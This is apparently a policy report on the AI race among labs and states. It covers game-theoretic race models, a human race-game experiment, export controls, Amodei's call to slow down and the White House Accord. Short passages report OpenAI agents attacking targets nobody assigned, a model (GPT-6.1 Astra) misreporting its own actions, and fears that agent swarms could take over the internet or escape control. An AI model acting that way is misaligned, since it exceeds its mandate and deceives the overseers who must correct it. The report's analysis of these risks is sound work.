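Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also assume a fixed pool of resources for the whole industry, which affects their policy conclusions. In their model, limiting firms' computing power always slows the arrival of AGI, but when there are few firms it can make disaster more likely, because firms with more resources can pursue both speed and safety. Governments that want to restrict computing power would need to know whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, which nobody has measured.

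### An estimate of how much faster labs race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the effect. Gan models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

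In this model, delay is useful because safety research continues in the meantime, so the labs reach each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by enough. A single rule for the whole industry would require a reduction of only 0.25% a month, which is the cost of waiting for the profits. For each of three racing labs, the hurdle is

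Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term is three times the industry's hurdle because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term, which is much larger, comes from the labs' competition for the winner's share.

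| Arrangement | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay limited to 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

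These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ to make three labs spend half their computing on research, so the importance of the contest is partly assumed. If the racing risk is 25% instead, a common rule still reduces it to about 4%, but the contest accounts for a little under half of the difference on average.

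The assumption about safety research matters more than any of these numbers. If labs learned nothing useful about safety during the extra months, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule would not delay anything. The case for slowing down therefore depends on having a good plan for using the time.

One careful lab achieves little in this model. If it follows the common rule alone, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. UChicago News describes Bueno de Mesquita's model more hopefully, saying that rivals should slow down in response to a convincing commitment. Gan finds that rivals may slow down or speed up, and that slight restraint may lead them to speed up when the prize for winning is small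 compared with the rest of a lab's business.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each lab still faces the 8.3% hurdle. If audits persuaded every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would respond by raising capability research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. With a common rule on capability research as well, the chance would fall to 4%.

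A reduction from 75% to 54% would still be well worth having. A pledge that doesn't limit speed can't be expected to slow labs down, so the more useful finding is that safer methods can themselves encourage labs to go faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

Gan also considers a case where labs publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. But real labs publish late and keep much of their research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also read the findings.

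### People playing the race

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had real people play a race game instead. In each round, the 338 participants, playing in pairs, chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1.0 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

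Unsafe development also earned more points in every round. It earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for safe development. But at the end, the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

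In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, Ann and Ben each finish on 9 steps with 59 points if both always play safe. If Ben plays unsafe only in the first round, he finishes on 9.5 steps with a 10% chance of a setback. He can then expect about 99 points, while Ann can expect 8.6. Ann cannot catch up by playing safe, because she and Ben would move at the same speed. One unsafe round of her own would bring her level and raise her expected score to 54. But if both play unsafe throughout, they tie on 13.5 steps and can expect only about 7 points each.

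Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants often chose unsafe development even at 90%, which makes more sense than it may seem, given how much Ben gained from a single unsafe round.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same in the next round nearly doubled. Players who started with unsafe development also tended to continue with it.

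The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind did choose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. But in the fullest statistical analyses, the effect of being behind applied when both players had just played safe, and it was significant in only one of two versions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the effect disappeared or reversed slightly. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again with new participants.

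The experiment also differs from the AI race in that Ben's setback hurts only Ben, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt Ann as well. The experiment therefore comes closer to testing whether the threat of private losses, such as lawsuits, makes people careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game and versions with up to five players. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the expected payoff. Models used very different strategies, and a model's choices could change when the same game was presented differently. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human participants in this game, let alone for lab executives.

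### Testing times and launch dates

Some evidence suggests that real labs behave as the theoretical models predict. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to keep to its launch date, one day before Google's developer conference. OpenAI denied cutting corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers six months with GPT-4 but was giving them only days with some newer models. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient, automated tests.

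That explanation may be partly right, since a shorter test is not always worse. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats the growing number of such reports as evidence that the leading companies neglect catastrophic risks.

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and he moved resources away from other planned products. This fits the idea that developers speed up when they fall behind, although they can speed up without testing less.

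Anthropic's early history is harder to fit into a winner-take-all model. *Time* magazine reported in 2024 that the company had finished a version of Claude in 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic's restraint did little to slow the other labs, much as Gan's model would predict. But Anthropic still became one of the leading developers after giving up its head start, so being first is probably worth less than many of the models assume.

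### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. His two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

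The Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) describes a three-part plan. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The US government could issue waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that American labs could set safety standards together. Democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, which might include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026) reports that Altman promised evaluators similar access and that Musk wrote "Dario is right".

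Many of the labs' employees shared the concern. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 of them had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, said that many safety researchers felt their companies were "trapped in a race". They felt that less conscientious people would take their place if they stopped, but that they might take part in enormous harm by continuing.

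At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. These positions are close to what Fudenberg and Koh would expect in the middle range, where firms would rather slow down together but will not do so alone.

Another possible explanation, less flattering, is that a slowdown could help the leader keep its position, even if its fears are genuine. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower one. Bueno de Mesquita offers a third explanation, that companies support common rules because those rules would relieve the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

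The companies' conduct does not show which explanation is right. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators access, the part of the plan that would slow it down little. The parts that would slow development depend on rivals and governments. A better test would be whether a lab accepts a binding limit that makes it lose its lead.

### When safety pays

Markets reward many kinds of safety. A model that deletes a customer's files or gives away their passwords is a bad product, and product quality is hard to separate from safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* therefore predicts that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own actions, fits that prediction.

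The strength of this incentive depends on who the customers are. CNAS (2026), a publication from a Washington national security think tank, notes that companies' commercial strategies may create more or less demand for safety and security. A bank will probably pay extra for a model that resists hackers, while someone who wants a cheap chatbot may not. Neither customer has much reason to pay to protect strangers from a biological weapon.

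Liability could fill part of this gap by making a company pay for harm to strangers. A lab as valuable as Anthropic can afford to compensate the victims of a billion-dollar accident, so the threat of being sued should make it careful about accidents of that size. But no company could pay anything like the full cost of a disaster that killed millions. A rational company would take too little care to prevent one, because much of the loss would fall on other people.

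*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can lead firms to deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, but can also lead them to wait and learn from their rivals' experiments. Waiting is more attractive when a firm can quickly copy a rival's success and avoid its mistakes. However, waiting does not protect the public from the firm that deploys first, and firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar.

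The last objection is that a leader with a large enough margin can slow down without losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model supports this, since a team chooses complete safety if its lead is at least as large as e, the level of enmity between teams. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its 2026 policy, where it promises, under certain conditions, to delay if it has a clear lead. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead is not always enough. The leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up with its models if the gap is small. If the gap is large, waiting means giving up a lot of growth while the existing models remain dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep racing. A lab that intends to use its lead for safety therefore has to do so early, before the danger is obvious to its investors and customers.

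## How national-champion policy and rivalry between states strengthen the race

A government could require every lab to accept a limit that none will accept alone. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown, but President Trump rejected the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributes the rejection to Trump's view that AI leadership is central to the American contest with China. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Rivalry between states can therefore keep labs racing even when the labs' leaders say they would rather slow down.

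### Five kinds of state support

Governments favour their AI companies by subsidising them, buying their products, controlling exports, relaxing rules and backing them in diplomacy. Some examples in the table favour one company, but most help a country's whole industry.

| Tool | United States | China | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies and cheap power | Tax breaks for data centres in most states; faster federal permits | Large computing clusters with cheap electricity | A planned €20 billion for AI "gigafactories" | Chips and data for teams building national models |
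| Procurement | Pentagon contracts for OpenAI and other labs | A ban on government purchases from 46 American companies | A French defence agreement with the developer Mistral | Services from Naver and Samsung SDS on a shared government AI platform |
| Export controls | Licences for selling advanced chips and, since November 2026, for renting them out abroad | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Dutch licences for ASML's chipmaking machines | Government approval for exports of key memory-chip technology |
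| Relief from regulation | An executive order against state AI laws | An exemption for models that companies don't offer to the public | Postponement of most "high-risk" rules to December 2027 | At least a year's grace before fines under its AI law |
| Diplomatic backing | A place for technology executives at Trump's May summit with Xi | A proposed world AI organisation that would share Chinese technology | A French deal with the United Arab Emirates for an AI campus | A deal for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips |

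China plans its support the most openly. *A Piece on the Board* (Jordamøn, 2026) describes a 141-page five-year plan, published in March 2026, that mentions AI more than 50 times. The *Financial Times* had reported the previous November that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. The purchasing ban followed on 22 June, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (深圳市商务发展促进中心, 2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

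American support relies more on contracts and access. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Associated Press' *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology* mentions the executives' trip to the summit.

Support of this kind can reinforce itself. Rivalry with another state makes a company's lead look like a national interest, so its government relaxes limits and buys its products. The company becomes harder to restrain and warns that any new rules would benefit the rival country. The rival government responds by helping its own companies, which makes the original lead seem more precarious. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

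### A company's lead as a national interest

In the summer of 2026 the US government defended Anthropic, a company it was fighting in court. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model, and the release set off a fall in American technology shares. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and threatened sanctions. Moonshot had allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own design changes.

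In *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*, Singh adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested using the Entity List against Chinese companies that illegally copy American models. Companies on that list generally can't buy advanced American technology.

The AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that talk of an arms race is valuable to American AI firms because it wins them backing from their own government and perhaps others. That seems right about the industry, but officials may care about the country's lead without caring which company holds it. Jordamøn points out that the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI within hours, and concludes that its ability to switch mattered far more than which company it chose.

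Officials also disagree about what leading means. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes between a military victory, which is a reason to keep the best technology from rivals, and an economic one, which resembles a race to secure oil. David Sacks, when he was Trump's AI adviser, took the economic view, defining winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". He preferred Chinese AI on American chips to Chinese AI on Chinese chips. President Biden's officials had tried to deny China American chips, and Anthropic wants tighter controls.

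Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, gains from the economic view, while the labs may lose. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The change helped one American champion sell to the competitors of others, so officials could not use "the national interest" to decide which company to favour.

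### Lighter rules for the sake of the lead

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced models a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to endanger that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). The government and the labs had been negotiating how long a review should last. One draft allowed up to 90 days before release, while some companies preferred about 14 (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

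This is unusually direct evidence because the president himself gave the rivalry as his reason. But he signed an order 12 days later. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asked companies for up to 30 days, closer to the period they preferred than to the longest period drafted.

Concern about hacking had kept the idea alive. In April, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called an urgent meeting of bank chief executives to warn them about Anthropic's Mythos model. Republicans were divided between supporting the industry and siding with voters who worried about their jobs and electricity bills. The wish to stay ahead of China delayed the order and may have weakened it, but a danger at home was enough to overcome the president's objection.

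### Whether a favoured company becomes hard to restrain

Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, argues that the companies ultimately have the power. The leading labs can do without government contracts, and Anthropic and OpenAI could leave the United States, although this would be costly. The government may struggle to do without the labs. Jordamøn reports that the armed forces were still using Claude in operations in Iran after Trump had ordered agencies to stop. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders realised how much they depended on it.

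The events of 2026 mostly suggest that the American government can constrain AI companies. The Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline in a day. A company that moved abroad would still need advanced chips, and American export law applies to those chips around the world.

China has also shown that moving abroad does little to protect a company from state intervention. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had relocated to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese officials reviewed the deal and had it reversed, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) recounts.

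This is the weakest step in the loop, at least for a single company, because a government that can replace one lab with another loses little by restraining either. Restraining all of a country's leading labs together is much harder, because no other domestic company could make up for the lost progress. Trump rejected that option in September.

### Citing China when someone proposes rules

American companies have used this argument for years. In 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Transformer's article, which draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, starts with his testimony.

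In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that California's AI safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan. It gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, expand government use of AI, and loosen copyright limits on training data.

An older story suggests that the argument about competition with China was sometimes a sales technique. In 2017, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to compete. An official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a pitch. Transformer is not a neutral observer of the industry, because its main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, but much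 of its evidence comes from companies' public statements.

There is better evidence that companies use the argument about China than that it works. California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, but the state passed a lighter one a year later despite the same warnings. Companies also cite China to support some rules. Dario Amodei has used the threat of Chinese power to argue for stricter chip controls. By September 2026 the argument no longer depended on the companies that had promoted it, since the president resisted a slowdown because of China even though the heads of the labs wanted one.

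### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports, including tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure and models trained on the state's "core data", according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Other exports would need a licence.

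ChinaTalk explains that a large model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model had met the computing condition by 20 October, but four had reached two trillion parameters. The parameter condition matters because many Chinese developers save computing power by building large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, which would apply to large or highly ranked models only if their developers had trained them on "important data".

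A Chinese company could still serve foreign customers through a website or an app. It would need permission to hand over a covered model's weights or to install the model on servers abroad, but technology already public would be exempt. Companies must register such exports until the final list takes effect. A social media account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the list as a proposal on 3 December.

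### The American rule on renting chips

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in a third country. In May 2026 the Commerce Department reminded exporters that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere (Quartz, 2026). That requirement still did not clearly cover a data centre in Malaysia that was not Chinese-owned but sold computing time to Chinese companies.

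A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence when a data centre outside the United States gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. At typical efficiency, that many chips would need about two years to match the largest Chinese training runs, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

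The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data-centre operator that starts renting these chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs a licence. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with some exceptions for American companies.

The government was divided over the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department described the rule in its announcement as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Because the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, the rule raises the same legal doubt as the June letter to Anthropic.

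### Moonshot's reported delays

Moonshot rents the computing power it uses for training and prefers overseas suppliers, which makes it one of the most exposed Chinese developers. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. It has been looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

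These accounts come from anonymous sources and describe what might happen after a complete loss of access, which has not occurred. American labs' efforts to block distillation have also slowed Moonshot, so nobody can yet attribute its delays to the chip rule alone. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says that blocking distillation mainly slows the refinement of existing models, while losing computing power affects the long initial training that a new flagship needs.

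Other developers, such as Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) and DeepSeek, may suffer less because they have been working with Huawei to train on its Ascend chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, the American rule will have given Huawei customers that might otherwise have stayed with Nvidia.

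### Retaliation, caution or both

Some Chinese measures are retaliation for American ones. In August 2026 China's commerce ministry announced five countermeasures after American agencies banned Chinese-made equipment and blacklisted 43 Chinese companies, according to *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026), a bulletin from CISTEC, a Japanese export-control centre. Rhodium Group, an American research firm, describes American controls and Chinese responses as a "snowball effect".

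The autumn measures on AI match that description less closely. Lian Jye Su, an analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, sees the Chinese draft as a response to Western demands for sovereignty over key technologies. In October, The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) quoted Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, as saying an American response was "only a matter of time", and the chip rule appeared a month later.

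But the order of events is weak evidence of a motive. Lawyers had long expected the American rule, and the gap it closed had existed for years. The Chinese ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and a ban on exporting tools for cyberattacks would make sense for that purpose whatever the United States did.

The draft may have made some Chinese models safer. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are weaker at offensive hacking and better at defence. Alibaba also withheld the weights of its latest flagship model. The companies had other reasons to be careful, since hackers had recently used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Even so, a policy that partly serves national advantage can also restrain companies, which a simple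 account of a race would not predict.

### National models for everyone else

Restrictions give countries a reason to build what they can no longer count on buying. China was the first large example. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that American chip limits were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* suggests that Chinese labs often published their model weights because they lacked the chips to serve many customers, and publishing a model let other companies run it on their own machines.

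The June 2026 letter to Anthropic had a similar effect on America's friends. Prospect's *Trump’s Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) argues that the letter made the case for sovereign AI, meaning systems a country can run without another government's permission. The article cites an estimate that three American companies control 85% of Canada's cloud computing. According to the Middle East Institute, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were already investing heavily in their own AI industries.

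Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they are likely to start with someone else's weights, and the most capable published weights are Chinese. According to Singh, Chinese models have accounted for at least 30% of business use every week since February on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. American controls meant to preserve a lead may therefore be increasing demand for Chinese models.

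This independence has limits. Nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded, but Beijing could prevent Chinese labs from publishing the next one, and Alibaba has already withheld a model. Chips are a bigger problem, because a country with its own model may still depend on Washington for the hardware to run it. After the November rule, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

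Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) predicted that many states would refuse to choose between American and Chinese technology and would use both. Using both would spread the risk without removing it, and would add few competitors at the frontier, where the race is most dangerous.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap depend on what people measure.

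| Measure | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | The gap has "effectively closed"; the best American model is a few percentage points ahead | Stanford HAI's 2026 index, quoted in Prospect |
| Time | Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and by between four and 14 | Epoch AI, January 2026 |
| Computing used in training | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Chinese models, against about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025 | Epoch AI |

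The figures are compatible. Chinese labs have come close to American test scores with far less computing power, partly through efficient design and perhaps partly through distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. The scores also cover only released models, and American labs keep stronger systems to themselves, so the real gap is probably wider than the first row suggests.

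People on both sides of the argument find support in this evidence. Those who favour racing conclude that America can't risk even a short pause, and that controls on chips and distillation target the two things keeping China close. Sceptics conclude that four years of chip controls have not given America a secure lead, and that rivals will soon copy whatever the leader achieves. The Moonshot reports strengthen the case that controls can slow a competitor, though how much will only become clear with the next generation of Chinese models.

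### Is it a race?

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He points to China's AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of the government's strategy, which concentrates on using AI throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top planning body compares AI to steam engines and electricity. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a national project to build AGI would require.

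Investment figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when Transformer made the comparison, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

That is good evidence about the government's declared priorities, but weaker evidence about the companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models of five to ten trillion parameters. Chinese developers could compete fiercely for customers, and get closer to dangerous abilities, without any order from Beijing. Official plans may also change, and leaders may intend more than they publish. There is clearly a commercial race. The evidence that the two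 governments are racing to reach superintelligence is much weaker, but American policy based on that belief could start such a race.

### Is it worth winning?

The argument for racing is easiest to defend if AI could give one state overwhelming power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons. The same year, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which democracies would develop AI quickly, restrict rivals' access to chips, and share the benefits with countries that joined them. A lead would then give them bargaining power and some time to make the technology safe, and it would keep an authoritarian government from setting the terms.

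Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind the race, that superintelligence would let one state dominate the others, is a reason not to race. Rivals would have every reason to stop a state's project before it succeeded, by sabotage or even a limited attack. If the system could defeat a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone. If its owners kept control, they would have so much power at home that democratic checks might not survive. Racing increases each danger because it rewards haste and secrecy.

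They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. To see the difference, suppose a state scores the four possible outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 2p on average and racing is worth 2 + 2p, so racing is always better, even if a state is certain that its rival has stopped. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 1 + 3p and racing is worth 2 + p, so holding back is better if the state is confident enough in its rival to put p above one half.

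The argument therefore depends on whether winning alone is better or worse than mutual restraint. Someone who thinks the labs will probably keep control of their systems, and that a Chinese victory would be a disaster, will see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's reply is strong against Aschenbrenner, because an advantage large enough to justify his race is also large enough to provoke an attack. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but gradual gains, and who therefore has a reason to compete but much less reason to fear a war. Katzke and Futerman themselves accept that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

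The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, doubt that China or the United States would attack a nuclear power over what looked like harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence.

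As for bargaining power, a commanding lead isn't a precondition for talks, since Washington and Beijing agreed to start a dialogue on AI in September 2026, when the gap between their models was small. The claim about safety is more important, but the American lead has averaged an estimated seven months, less than the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the danger. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, particularly if Moonshot's fears prove correct. But extra months make AI safer only if the leader uses them for safety work, and Trump turned down a slowdown to stay ahead.

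## Industry self-policing: the White House Accord and its precedents

President Trump rejected a coordinated slowdown in September 2026 but accepted the companies' offer to supervise themselves. On 29 September, he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. That day he also ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". He described the standards as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

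### Why rivals might police one another

An accident at one company can hurt a whole industry, because frightened customers avoid similar products and legislators write rules for everyone. Each company therefore has some reason to care how its rivals behave.

Suppose one of six labs is careless. Each year it has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost every lab $10 billion in lost business and new regulation. The careless lab could remove the risk by spending $3 billion a year on precautions, but it won't, because its own expected loss is only $1 billion. The other five also expect to lose $1 billion each. If inspecting the careless lab and making it take precautions costs $1.5 billion, none of the five will pay for that alone, but all of them gain if they split the bill.

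This example ignores competition. After an accident, some of the careless lab's customers would probably move to its rivals. If each rival expected to win $10 billion of new business that way, none would have a financial reason to prevent the accident.

Even companies that share an interest in safety need to be able to monitor each other and punish those that break the rules. They also need to fear something worse if self-policing fails, such as strict regulation or closure. Without that fear, each will be tempted to leave the effort to the others.

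### Four layers of control in each company

The Accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length.

| Layer | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep them from hacking | How dangerous a model may be before the company must stop |
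| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can halt training or a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Who qualifies, what they may see and who reads their findings |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from staff and auditors, and make sure problems are fixed | Whether it can overrule the chief executive |

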